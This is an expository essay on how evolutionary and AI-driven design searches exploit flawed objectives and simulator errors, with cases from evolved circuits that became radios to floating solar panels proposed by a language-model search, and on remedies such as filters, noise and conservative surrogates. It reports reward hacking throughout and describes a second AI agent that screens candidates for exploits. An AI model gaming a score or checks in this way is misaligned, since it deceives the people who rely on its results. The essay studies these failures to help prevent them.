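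The scoring function explains why such a poor signal scored so well. The amplitude term rewarded amplifiers from the first generation, whatever they amplified. The frequency readings covered only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles of a 25 kHz wave, and a signal from a computer could be steady enough over that time to pass. The problem was mainly a wrong objective, because Layzell wanted a circuit that generated a wave, but the score measured only the wave at the output, wherever it came from. Narrow test conditions also contributed, since the computers were running during the tests. A longer sampling time would have exposed the fluctuating frequency, and a metal enclosure would have blocked the signal.

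Bird and Layzell write that it "seems" the circuits amplified radio signals, and they describe no trial with the computers switched off. The high impedance and unstable output fit their explanation well, but they inferred the source of the signals. They also do not say how many circuits were radios or how many of the 20 runs produced them, so the experiment gives no rate for this kind of failure.

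Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) simplifies the results. It describes a single circuit that passed the hum of a nearby computer straight into the oscilloscope, and it says that the circuit "cheated". The research paper describes several such circuits, whose scores came from the frequency converter and the amplitude reading. Layzell told Salon that he felt "a mixture of respect and humor", as when a child solves a common problem in an original way. A later paper on the radio used the words "We achieved this" when describing the aerial and the high impedance, as if the researchers had designed them. The journal later published a correction crediting the circuits.

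### The soldering iron and the order of the switches

Some of the evolved oscillators worked properly until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. The laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive mains filtering, but apparently a tiny disturbance still reached the circuits and stopped them.

When the researchers loaded the circuit onto the board again, it worked whether the soldering iron was on or off, whereas the NOT gate had needed the oscilloscope. But the computer had to set the switches in the original order. When the researchers had it set the same switches in a different order, the finished wiring was identical but the circuit did not oscillate. Bird and Layzell suggest that the original sequence left behind some initial condition, such as a charge, that the oscillation needed in order to start.

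Both weaknesses come from narrow test conditions. The search had always loaded circuits in one order, and it measured each for only a few milliseconds, which left little time for anything in the room to disturb it. The dependence on order would be a particular problem for a manufacturer, because a complete wiring diagram does not record the sequence in which the connections were made and so would not be enough to reproduce the circuit.

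Jason Lohn, who led research on evolvable systems at NASA's Ames Research Center, told Salon that researchers sometimes power an experiment through a faulty wire by mistake, and that repairing the wire often ruins many of the most promising circuits.

### Can a physical search invent a sensor?

Bird and Layzell saw the radio as a rare example of a machine acquiring a new sense, roughly as animals have, and not just as a failed oscillator. The small bones of the mammalian ear evolved from bones that once supported gills and later braced jaws. The search on Layzell's board similarly put existing parts, a copper track and an open switch, to a new use.

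Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible for a device to develop a new sensor in a simulation. A programmer has to specify how each stimulus affects each simulated part, and will leave out most of the physical world to keep the computation manageable. The search can then use only the stimuli that the programmer included. Nobody simulating an oscillator would have included radio interference from the computer running the program. According to Bird and Layzell, a device can develop a new sensor if it is in the physical world, its parts have no fixed roles, and those parts respond to many kinds of stimulus.

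They knew of only one earlier device that had done this, an electrochemical "ear" grown in the 1950s by Gordon Pask. Pask was a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms. He put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current between them. Iron threads formed where the current was strongest. Because the threads conducted better than the solution, they drew more current and kept growing, competing for the limited supply, while unused threads dissolved. Pask rewarded the responses he wanted by increasing the current, which allowed more growth without dictating its form. Vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and chemistry all affect how the threads grow, so any of them could in principle become an input.

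*Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (Bird and Di Paolo, 2008) recounts how the ear began, drawing on the memories of Pask's collaborator Stafford Beer. One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and Beer cut pieces out of the threads and watched them grow back. They wanted a harder test, so they decided to reward the dish for responding to sound. They hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street in London to pick up the dawn traffic, and Pask said, "It's growing an ear." In later experiments, Pask trained a dish in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. He also grew systems that detected magnetism and differences in acidity.

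The evidence for the ear is thinner than for the radio. Beer published his account in 2001 and could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the dish. Bird and Di Paolo lack clear details of the experiments and know of no independent replication. Research on related materials continues. *Sprouting Fields of Conducting Polymer Dendrites as Evolving Organic Electrochemical Frameworks* (2026) is about conducting plastic filaments that grow and branch under electrical stimulation, and suggests that they could lead to circuits that adapt according to their history.

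The claim about simulation is also open to dispute. Taylor (2003), in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, agrees that organisms in most simulations cannot evolve new ways of interacting with their surroundings. He attributes this to the rigid boundary between organism and environment in those models, and proposes a model with a less rigid one. Bird, Layzell and colleagues (2003), in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, concede that it is undecided whether a purely computational process can evolve such interactions. The argument is strongest as a practical one, because a simulator could include radio waves only if someone had thought to add them.

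The radio is also a sensor in a rather weak sense. It picked up a signal that nobody wanted, and the circuit used it only to imitate an oscillator. Pask's dish was rewarded for responding to sound, a stimulus that he and Beer had chosen, and it developed the means of detecting that sound by itself. This makes Pask's ear the better model for an engineer who wants a robot to develop new sensors. Bird described the radio to Salon as an "intuition pump", a vivid example that helps people think about a problem, which seems about right.

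### The cost in generality

Bird and Layzell accept that circuits relying on particular conditions in their surroundings do not always generalise well. They compare these circuits to organisms that can specialise because their habitats do not change, and say that general solutions appear only where conditions vary. They think constraining the search would make the circuits easier to understand, but would give up the possible advantages of unconventional design, including new sensors.

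An oscillator whose frequency changes by 30% with a new set of transistors is useless in a product, even if it can also receive radio. Someone who wants a new sensor may be willing to accept more fragility, but even then robustness and the discovery of new sensors conflict less than Bird and Layzell suggest. An engineer who wants a circuit to detect radio waves could present the waves in every test and vary the other conditions, much as Thompson did with his five chips, and the search could still turn a copper track into an aerial.

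In 1998 Layzell thought Thompson's method was the only practical way to evolve reproducible circuits that work across a wide temperature range, but he worried that it would rule out useful physical effects before anyone had discovered them. His own board already supported part of the method. Its software can divide the grid in two and run each candidate on two sets of components, which shows the experimenter how much the differences between them matter. The published accounts of the oscillators and the radio describe no run that used this feature.

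## Designs that exploit errors in a simulator

A simulator can leave out parts of the physical world, and it can also produce forces, motion or light that would not occur in reality. In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved virtual creatures in a physics simulator. He had to correct the physics and scoring several times before the creatures swam, walked and jumped believably.

### Sims's creatures

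Each creature consisted of rigid blocks connected by joints, with a small network of simple functions that turned sensor readings into forces at the joints. Both the body and the network evolved. A typical run lasted 50 to 100 generations. In each generation, the program simulated 300 creatures for about ten seconds apiece, kept the best fifth and bred replacements for the rest.

Lehman and colleagues report that Sims scored walking creatures by their average speed over the ground. He hoped for limbs or snakelike motion, but the search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of which somersaulted to get further. When a rigid body 20 metres tall topples, its centre moves about 10 metres sideways, which averages 1 metre per second over a ten-second test. The flaw was in the objective, which counted falling as walking, rather than in the simulator, since a real tower would move too.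 Sims fixed it by running the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking before starting the test.

The swimmers exploited a real error in the physics. A simulator cannot follow motion continuously, so it advances in small time steps of length Δt. Sims at first used the simplest rule, Euler's method, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step:

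new position = old position + velocity × Δt

new velocity = old velocity + acceleration × Δt

Treating speed and acceleration as constant within each time step does little harm when things move slowly. When something vibrates quickly, its acceleration changes a lot within a step, and the errors can add energy. For a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (2πfΔt)², where f is the number of bounces per second and Δt is the length of the step in seconds. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the weight gains 0.4% per step at one bounce per second and 39% per step at ten. Sims's swimmers twitched small body parts very fast and used the energy added by errors of this kind to speed through the water. The published version of his simulator uses a better method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the length of the step.

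The jumpers exploited the collision code. A simulator typically pushes overlapping blocks apart, and a badly calculated push can add energy that the creature didn't supply. Creatures that knocked two of their own corners together in a certain way flew into the air. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims offers a video with "bloopers", outtakes of creatures cheating in unexpected ways.

### Time steps, overflow and missing limits

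Other cases that Lehman and colleagues collected are closer to ordinary engineering. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, made of small cells, to move across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which made the accuracy of the simulation depend on the design. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. Because the time steps were then long, the robots' lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a force that made the robots vibrate and drift along quickly. The team responded by increasing the damping at the ground, raising the minimum size of a robot and changing the rule for the time step.

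In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. To score well, a program had to stop the aircraft quickly with little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers, which made Feldt suspicious. The winning programs braked so hard that the force became too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress in a landing that would have wrecked the aircraft. Rejecting any run with an overflow would fix the problem, though Lehman and colleagues do not describe the repair. Feldt went on to use evolution deliberately to find faults in software.

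Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that met every formal requirement and was twice as good as the designs that another optimisation method had found. However, one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had thought to specify a maximum thickness, which would have ruled out this design.

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow "buckyball" molecule. Their search scored each arrangement by its energy, calculated with a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, where the model gave a very low energy. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but the next search reached low energies by breaking a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

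### Solar panels that floated and let light through

A horizontal solar panel misses much of the morning and evening light. At 7 a.m. on the summer solstice in Boston, the sun is about 20° above the horizon, and the panel catches only a third of the light it would if it faced the sun. In 2012 Bernardi and colleagues showed that three-dimensional arrangements of panels can collect several times more energy from the same patch of roof. One of their designs was an open-topped cube with panels on the floor and four walls.

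Brenner and colleagues set out to improve on it. They gave the 2012 paper to Antigravity, Google's coding agent, which found the original simulation code, got it running and reproduced the main results. It also identified several small errors, such as an outdated refractive index in the calculation for reflected light, and the researchers corrected them. A language model then proposed designs by repeatedly rewriting a program that lists the corners of triangular panels.

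The score was the energy a structure would generate on 21 June 2011 in Boston. The simulator divides each panel into small cells. For every six minutes from sunrise to sunset, it draws a line from the centre of each cell towards the sun and checks whether the line crosses another panel. If it does, the cell is in shadow. The lit part of a panel generates

power = T(θ) × I × cos θ × A × 0.12

where θ is the angle between the sunlight and a line perpendicular to the panel, T(θ) is the fraction of light that gets through the panel's cover, I is the strength of direct sunlight, A is the lit area and 0.12 is the efficiency of the cells. The simulator also follows reflected light for one bounce, then adds up the power over the day.

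The first search produced designs that collected about four times as much energy as a flat panel, with several panels hanging in mid-air so that light could pass beneath them. Brenner and colleagues say these designs violate the laws of physics, but the calculation of the light may well have been correct. The objective was wrong because the score did not include weight or require anything to hold the panels up.

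Antigravity proposed a connectivity check that starts from the triangles touching the ground and keeps adding triangles that share a corner with one already included, until it can add no more. If any triangle is left over, part of the structure is floating, and the design receives a heavy penalty. The check removed the floating panels, but it tests only whether panels touch. A large panel attached by a single corner would pass, although a strong wind would probably tear it off.

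Other designs placed panels outside the permitted box to escape shadows, so the researchers enforced its boundaries. With the connectivity check in place, the search again produced very high scores, this time from slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. The gaps between the stacked panels were so small that the simulator let light pass through the upper panel, and the panels below collected the same light again. Brenner and colleagues attribute this to the limited precision of the computer's arithmetic. Many ray tracers ignore any surface very close to the start of a ray, because rounding errors could otherwise make a panel shade itself, and a rule like this would produce the effect they describe. To fix the problem, the researchers penalized overlapping panels.

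After these repairs, Brenner and colleagues ran new searches with different limits on the total panel area:

| Design | Panel area, as a multiple of the base | Energy in one day (mWh) | Relative to flat panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012.3 | 1.00 |
| "High Table" | up to 3 | 2,011.8 | 1.99 |
| Open cube (human design) | 5 | 2,265.3 | 2.24 |
| South-facing cavity | up to 5 | 2,330.5 | 2.30 |
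| "Tilted Waffle" | up to 20 | 2,314.1 | 2.29 |

The High Table has east and west walls and a roof, and it collects 88.8% of the open cube's energy with 40% less panel area. The cavity, which is open to the south and has a divider down the middle, collects 2.9% more energy than the cube from an equal area. These structures save roof space but not panels, since the cavity needs five times the panel area of a flat installation to generate 2.3 times the energy.

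### Whether any exploit remained

The repaired designs make physical sense. Their vertical walls catch the low morning and evening sun, and none has a surprisingly high score. The search that produced the waffle could use four times as much panel area as the cavity but scored no higher. If light still passed through panels, that search should have scored much higher by stacking them, so the result suggests that the repair closed the large leak.

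The waffle's score, which is lower than the cavity's, also shows that the search was incomplete. Any design that satisfies the limit of five times the base also satisfies the limit of twenty, so the best design under the looser limit must collect at least as much as the cavity. Brenner and colleagues interpret the lower score as a hint of a physical ceiling, but the search may have stopped too early. If it missed a legitimate design as good as the cavity, it could also have missed one that exploits an error in the simulator.

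Brenner and colleagues report no test with smaller cells or shorter time intervals, no second ray tracer and no prototype of the new designs. These missing checks matter most for the 2.9% lead, which an ordinary calculation error could explain. Some errors would affect the cube and the cavity equally and cancel out, but the cavity's divider adds moving shadow edges, where dividing the panels into cells is least accurate. The High Table result is safer, because an error of a few per cent would still leave it with most of the cube's energy.

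The stated sizes also conflict, since the method describes a box 20 metres wide, while the flat panel's peak output of 122.7 milliwatts implies a base about 3.5 centimetres across. The ratios between the designs do not depend on this, because light rays behave the same way at either scale. But if a ray tracer's tolerance for rounding is a fixed distance, gaps that are negligible in a large structure could matter in a tiny one.

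Even if the simulator is now correct, Brenner and colleagues tested the design for a single day, which they chose for illustration. The waffle's partitions tilt 19° to the south, which matches the sun's angle from the vertical at noon on the summer solstice. In late December that angle is about 66°. A structure for a real roof would need a score covering the whole year, including cloudy days, when much of the light is indirect.

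### Whether repairing exploits one by one converges

Sims and Cheney both produced believable movement after a few repairs to their simulators. If a simulator has only a few serious errors, and each repair removes one without adding another, repairs will eventually remove them all. The carbon project stopped after one repair and a second exploit, so nobody knows how many more exploits there were.

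Fixing one exploit can also lead to another. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. The search produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked its foot into the air as it toppled and improved the score nearly tenfold. Dharna and colleagues report that programs learning to play the video game StarCraft II earned points for damaging enemy shields, so they let the shields recover and damaged them again. After the researchers closed this loophole, the programs broke the simulator itself.

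In all these cases, someone had to notice that a result was absurd. In the solar-panel study, Antigravity and a human expert examined the high-scoring designs, Antigravity wrote a patch, and the search started again. This process ends when neither sees anything wrong, so it tends to remove the obvious exploits and leave the ones that look like good engineering. Floating panels are easy to spot and a fourfold gain is suspicious, but an exploit that raised the score of a sensible-looking box by 3% would probably survive.

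More frequent inspection can stop a candidate with an inflated score from dominating the search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second AI agent reads the code of every candidate that passes its test and bars any suspected exploit from becoming a parent of later candidates. This still relies on the agent recognising the exploit.

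A simulator can also change after its errors are repaired. In a comparison of methods for evolving robot bodies, *Panini* (2026) reports that one method won seven of eight runs on one computer and four of eight on another, with identical code and random seeds. The entire difference came from a minor update to the physics simulator that changed some default settings. The study does not report an exploit, but it shows that conclusions about a search may not hold in the next version of the simulator.

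### Checkerboards in structural design

Structural engineers have dealt more thoroughly with a simulator exploit in topology optimisation, where a program decides which parts of a region to fill with material and which to leave empty, usually to make a structure as stiff as possible for its weight. In the 1990s, these programs often filled parts of a structure with a checkerboard of solid and empty elements, the small blocks into which the simulation divides the region. Sigmund and Petersson (1998) recount in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* that people first took the pattern for some kind of optimal microstructure. Later analysis showed that the simulation greatly overestimated the stiffness of checkerboards. The solid squares touch only at their corners, where a real structure would be extremely weak.

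Pimanov and Oseledets (2017), in *Regularization of topology optimization problem by the FEM a posteriori error estimator*, explain why a search tends towards such patterns. For a broad class of these problems, they show that

true cost = computed cost + (simulation error)²

The score here might be how far a structure gives way under its load, or the average temperature of a heated plate, so lower is better. The error is the difference between the exact and computed solutions, measured as an energy. Its square is never negative, so the simulator never makes a design look worse than it is. A search can therefore lower the computed score either by improving the design or by increasing the error. The equation does not cover every score. For example, the computed stress at a single point can be too high or too low.

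A checkerboard design for conducting heat out of a plate had a score of 0.076 (lower is better) on the original mesh of 8,192 elements. The same shape was then divided into smaller and smaller elements. With 256 times as many elements, the score had risen by 32% to 0.100 and was still rising. Adding a penalty for the estimated error to the score led the search to produce tree-like designs instead of checkerboards.

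Sigmund and Petersson review other repairs. Some software smoothed the final picture, which hid the pattern without correcting the calculation. More elaborate elements mostly prevented checkerboards but took longer to compute, and with one popular method they worked only under certain settings. Sigmund and Petersson warn that an engineer who relies on rules of thumb "simply produces pictures that people want to see". They contrast this with changing the problem so that it has a definite solution and proving that the computed designs approach it.

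Bourdin (2001), in *Filters in topology optimization*, proved that the design problem has a best design when a filter is used, and that the computed designs approach a best design as the elements shrink. With the filter, the simulator calculates the stiffness at each point from a weighted average of the material within a fixed distance, so it treats a fine checkerboard as uniform material of half density. With a typical setting, the method gives half-dense material only an eighth of the stiffness of solid material, so the checkerboard is no longer worth using. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) gives a related guarantee that checkerboards cannot persist on ever finer meshes in two or three dimensions.

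This is much stronger than removing bad designs one at a time, because it covers every pattern that depends on the mesh, including those nobody has seen yet. However, the guarantee applies to ever finer meshes, so results from a particular coarse mesh can still be misleading, and the proof doesn't check whether the engineer entered the right loads. Brenner and colleagues could similarly set a minimum size for panels and gaps, well above the ray tracer's tolerance. That would rule out all designs based on tiny gaps, but it would need testing because no comparable proof exists for their simulator.

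### Numerical errors in recent designs

Other recent engineering papers rarely report exploits as dramatic as the floating panels. They more often report moderate errors that a closer calculation reveals. In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), a study of electronic modules that switch large currents, changing the mesh changed the computed stress in the ceramic layer by up to 16% in some designs. Car shapes in *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026) were meant to cut drag by 30% according to a surrogate model, but they cut it by between 14% and 21% in a flow simulation. Part of the gap arose because the surrogate covered only one component of drag.

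Some optics researchers routinely recalculate their final designs. *Efficient first-principles inverse design of nanolasers* (2025) used a square grid with 40-nanometre spacing during the search, then calculated all reported results on a 20-nanometre mesh that followed the outline of the finished shape. This guards against designs that benefit from the jagged edges of the original grid.

A finer calculation with the same solver does not always reveal an error. *Design and Optimization of Metasurfaces for Silicon Photonics* (2026), a doctoral thesis, examined a common type of solver that represents a surface as a sum of waves. Engineers usually add more waves until the answer stops changing. The thesis reconstructed the structure that the solver was processing and found ripples in it that did not shrink as the number of waves grew. In places, the material's calculated response to an electric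 field passed through zero, which can produce light patterns that do not exist in reality. The answer could therefore stop changing and still be wrong. The rest of the thesis relied on a different type of solver, which does not have this problem.

*Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) measured how much a designer can lose by relying on a simple simulator that needs little computation. Flynn used both this simulator and more detailed models to score all 21,362 designs in a limited set of genetic circuits, which are combinations of biological parts that make a cell carry out a logical operation. Across 72 comparisons, the design that the simple simulator scored highest fell short of the best design under the more detailed models by an average of 37% of the difference between the best and worst designs. It matched the best design in only six comparisons. Some of this shortfall was not simulator error,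 because some of the detailed models measured properties the simple simulator ignored, such as how much a circuit slows the cell's growth.

Flynn then judged one set of designs proposed by language models on two measures, growth and how clearly the circuit separates "on" from "off". The simpler simulator ranked the wrong design first for growth, and the loss on that measure rose from 0.56 to 0.67 of the full range as the models searched harder for a high simulator score. For separation, the simulator's top-ranked design was the best one, and more searching reduced the loss from 0.31 to 0.20. Using about a third of the computation to rescore the top designs with the detailed model removed most of the avoidable loss, though Flynn chose that fraction using the same data. The detailed models combine laboratory measurements of individual parts, and Flynn did not test any complete circuit in a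 living cell.

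## How well simulated designs work once built

Engineers measure a reality gap by building a design and comparing its actual performance with its simulated performance. This also tests designs that look sensible, which people looking for absurd results would miss. The loss among three robots printed in 2000 ranged from almost nothing to nearly three quarters of the simulated performance.

### Matching the noise of a real robot

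In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey of Sussex, Thompson's university, tested how much random noise a robot simulator should contain. They used the Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. Its eight infrared sensors detect nearby objects and can also measure the surrounding brightness. They wrote equations for the sensors, motors and wheels, then set the constants from measurements on the real robot. They also measured how much the readings and speeds fluctuated when nothing else changed.

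They evolved small neural networks to control the simulated robot in two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a desk lamp. For each task they did five runs with no noise, five with the measured amount and five with double that, for a total of 30. Each run scored 1,000 networks in about 40 minutes to an hour. The same trials on the real robot would have taken 11 hours, not counting the time to return it to the start.

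The researchers then loaded the evolved networks into the real Khepera and marked, out of 10, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. Each figure below is the average of five runs:

| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

Four of the ten networks evolved without noise scored below 6, as did two of the ten evolved with double noise and none of the ten evolved with the measured noise. The researchers scored the networks themselves, by eye, so the small differences between no noise and double noise mean little. The advantage of the measured noise is more convincing because it is larger and appears in both tasks.

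If a simulation has too little noise, the evolved design can rely on a precision that the real robot lacks. One network evolved without noise always turned the simulated robot exactly 90 degrees, which kept it moving round the room indefinitely without touching anything. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this route and hit objects on one side, because the network did not use the sensors there.

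If a simulator has too much noise, the search can produce designs that depend on it. One light-seeking network used two sensors, one on each side of the robot, and each drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were only just lit, so their readings fell in the lowest band that the network distinguished. In the simulator, the doubled noise occasionally pushed both readings into a higher band at once, which drove the robot forwards. The real sensors were not noisy enough for this, so the real robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the rear wall. Its match with the simulation scored 2 out of 10, the lowest of all 30 runs.

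Both failures came from a wrong model. Adding noise makes a simulator harder to exploit only if the noise is realistic. Some of the same researchers had suggested earlier that adding more noise than had been measured might blur a simulator's other errors, but Jakobi and colleagues found only inconclusive support for this. Their simulator ignored differences between individual sensors, yet its results still transferred well with the measured noise. Doubling the noise made the match between simulation and reality worse in both tasks. They also warned that the Khepera, with its very accurate motors, was probably far easier to simulate than many other robots.

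### Printed robots that slipped

In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) evolved the bodies of robots as well as their controllers. The robots were made of bars, ball joints and motors that lengthened or shortened a bar, and a few artificial neurons controlled the motors. The search started with 200 empty designs and scored each new one by how far its centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of the neural network. The simulator handled only slow movement, in which the robot is balanced at every moment. It included friction, and Lipson and Pollack added noise, partly to help the designs work despite differences between simulation and reality.

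After 300 to 600 generations, the researchers printed three of the winning designs in plastic and snapped in the motors. The printed robots travelled 35, 18 and 15 cm. They were smaller than the simulated ones, so the physical distances below are scaled up to allow for this.

| Robot | Simulated distance (cm) | Physical distance (cm) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 | 0.3% |
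| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 | 62% |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 | 73% |

Lipson and Pollack write that the robots "faithfully reproduced" the simulated behaviour. This fairly describes how they moved, since each pushed or dragged itself along as it had in the simulator, but two of them travelled much less far than simulated. Lipson and Pollack attribute this to limbs slipping on the floor, which meant that the simulated friction was unrealistic.

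Of the three robots, the fastest in simulation was not the fastest once built. The pusher went more than twice as far as the tetrahedron in simulation, but the real tetrahedron went 64% further than the real pusher. The higher a robot's simulated score, the more its performance fell when it was built. A search that rewards distance would produce this pattern if it favoured limbs that gripped better in the simulator than on a real floor. However, with only three robots, this order would occur by chance one time in six.

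### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

One remedy is to finish the search on the real machine. Jakobi and colleagues report that Nolfi and colleagues evolved controllers for a Khepera robot in simulation. These transferred badly to the real robot, but continuing evolution on it for a few generations produced successful controllers. This method adapts the population to a single robot and requires a physical test of every candidate in those generations.

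Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, used physical tests more sparingly. They suspected that the best controllers in a simulator often score well because of effects it models badly, and that searching for the highest score therefore leads away from designs that transfer. So they searched for controllers that combined a high simulated score with a small difference between simulated and real behaviour.

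Measuring this difference for every candidate would require thousands of physical tests, so the program estimates it:

1. It runs a few controllers on the real robot and measures how far the behaviour of each departs from the simulation.
2. It predicts the difference for all other controllers from these results, assuming that controllers that behave alike in the simulator will transfer about equally well.
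3. It favours controllers that no other controller beats on both goals at once.
4. From time to time it tests another controller on the robot, preferably one that behaves unlike those already tested, and updates its predictions.

Suppose a four-legged robot can hop or crawl, and hopping is faster in the simulator. If the real robot falls over when it hops, the program predicts a large difference between simulation and reality for every similar hop, and the search shifts to fast ways of crawling. The simulator still gets hopping wrong, but the search can now use a rough estimate of which movements the simulator predicts accurately.

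Koos and colleagues tried the method on a small wheeled robot that had to navigate a maze and on a four-legged walking robot with eight motors. In both cases, about ten physical tests were enough to find controllers that performed and transferred well. However, the method also avoids good designs that the simulator models inaccurately. A hop that works in reality but looks different in simulation gets the same penalty as one that fails. The map's accuracy also depends on the measure of similarity, since two gaits can look alike in a simulator while only one depends on friction.

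### Searching against a learned predictor

Unlike a robot simulator, which at least calculates forces from physical laws, a surrogate model learns from examples, and its predictions can be badly wrong for designs unlike those in its training data. Suppose an engineer trains one on brackets with walls 2 to 6 mm thick, and within that range thinner walls always gave more stiffness for the weight. The model may predict that 0.2 mm walls would be better still, although they would buckle. The search then chooses them because their predicted score is highest, and the training data has no walls that thin to correct the prediction.

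Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe a common way of searching such a model:

next design = current design + η × (slope of the predicted score at the current design)

where η sets the size of the step. The slope shows which small changes would raise the prediction fastest. Each step follows it uphill, so errors that make designs look too good attract the search, while errors in the other direction only cause it to miss something.

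Their remedy is to train the model to be pessimistic about the places where a search is likely to end up. During training, the program repeatedly takes a known design, climbs 50 steps uphill on the current model and lowers the prediction for the design it reaches. It also raises the predictions for known designs, so that the model does not become pessimistic about everything. The training minimises

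½ × (mean squared error on the known designs) + α × (mean prediction for the climbed designs − mean prediction for the known designs)

If α is very small, this is ordinary training, and the search can exploit the model as before. If α is very large, the model predicts poor performance for every unfamiliar design, and the search never leaves the known ones. The final search also takes 50 steps, which keeps it in the region where the model was trained to make cautious predictions. The method did best on four of seven test tasks.

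Forbidding the search to move far from the data would rule out many of the designs worth finding. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Design-Bench* that the best designs in practical problems usually lie at the edge of the existing data. Design-Bench is a set of eight tasks for comparing methods that must work from a fixed set of past results. The tasks include designing DNA sequences, robot bodies and superconducting materials.

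The benchmark scores designs without building them, so it does not measure a reality gap directly. A physics simulator scores the robot bodies. Making and measuring each proposed superconductor would be too slow, so the "true" score comes from a second learned model, trained on more data. For materials outside its training data, this model's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ranking. That is good, but a method could still score highly by proposing materials that the model overrates. A learned model also scores a drug-design task. The two DNA tasks are sounder because the binding strength of every possible sequence is already known.

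Researchers now have many alternatives to pessimistic training. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) compares a new method with nine others. One of the nine is the conservative model of 2021, another trains the model to put designs in the right order instead of predicting their exact scores, and a third uses a generative model to pull proposals back towards the known data. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. Its own method had the best average rank, but that rank was 3.1, so on some tasks it finished a few places below first.

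Qian and colleagues also explain why a model that is accurate on average can be useless for design. They cite a proof by Balkanski and Singer about a family of bowl-shaped functions with values between 0 and 1. A model can learn to predict nearly all of such a function's values well, and the minimum is easy to find if the function is fully known. Yet no method that sees only a practical number of random samples can be relied on to find a point whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum, because the samples almost never show where the minimum is.

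Qian and colleagues prove that, for several standard search methods, it is enough for the model to be accurate along the path the search takes. Their own method therefore uses existing data to construct plausible paths from poor designs to better ones, and trains on those paths. But nobody knows the search's path in advance, and an early error can lead it to designs the model has had no training on.

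In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) show that a surrogate's accuracy on random candidates can be a poor guide to its accuracy on the candidates it selects. They trained two surrogates by the same recipe. On random candidates, one overestimated the score by more than a set tolerance 24.7% of the time, and the other 25.2%. They then had each surrogate repeatedly select the candidate it scored highest from pools of 1,000. One surrogate never overestimated its selection by more than the tolerance, and the other always did. The surrogates differed in whether their errors fell on the candidates they ranked highest.

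In another of Ma and Zhao's tests, a surrogate trained only on the poorer half of the candidates predicted a score of 0.43 for its choice, but the actual score was 0.34. The candidates were settings for machine-learning programs, so Ma and Zhao could evaluate every one, which is rarely possible with physical devices. But the results come from the way a search uses a predictor, which isn't specific to software.

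### Radio circuits made of pixels

Despite these problems, radio engineers have built working hardware by searching against surrogate models. In *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners*, Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026) designed the combiner for a Doherty amplifier, which is used in radio transmitters. A Doherty amplifier saves power by using one transistor for weak signals and adding a second for strong ones. The combiner is a metal pattern that joins the transistors' outputs, and it must present the right electrical resistance to each transistor at both signal levels.

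The researchers divided the combiner into a 15 by 15 grid of squares, each either metal or bare, which gives 2²²⁵ possible patterns. They simulated about 75,000 random patterns and trained a neural network on the results. The network predicts a new pattern's electrical behaviour in under a millisecond, and an evolutionary algorithm used it to score candidates. The researchers aimed to keep the resistances within 10% of their ideal values from 2.6 to 2.8 GHz.

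They also enlarged every metal square by 20%, so that squares meeting at a corner overlap and conduct electricity in the built device as well as in the simulation. In structural design, by contrast, checkerboards gave misleading simulation results because their squares touched only at the corners.

Zhou and colleagues first checked the two chosen patterns in a full electromagnetic simulator and found only minor differences from the network's predictions. They then built both amplifiers and measured them:

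| Measurement, 2.6–2.8 GHz | Amplifier 1 | Amplifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at full power | 71.2–73.1% | 75.2–76.5% |
| Efficiency at a quarter of full power | 57.3–64.6% | 56.3–63.8% |
| Maximum output | 26–30 watts | 27–30 watts |

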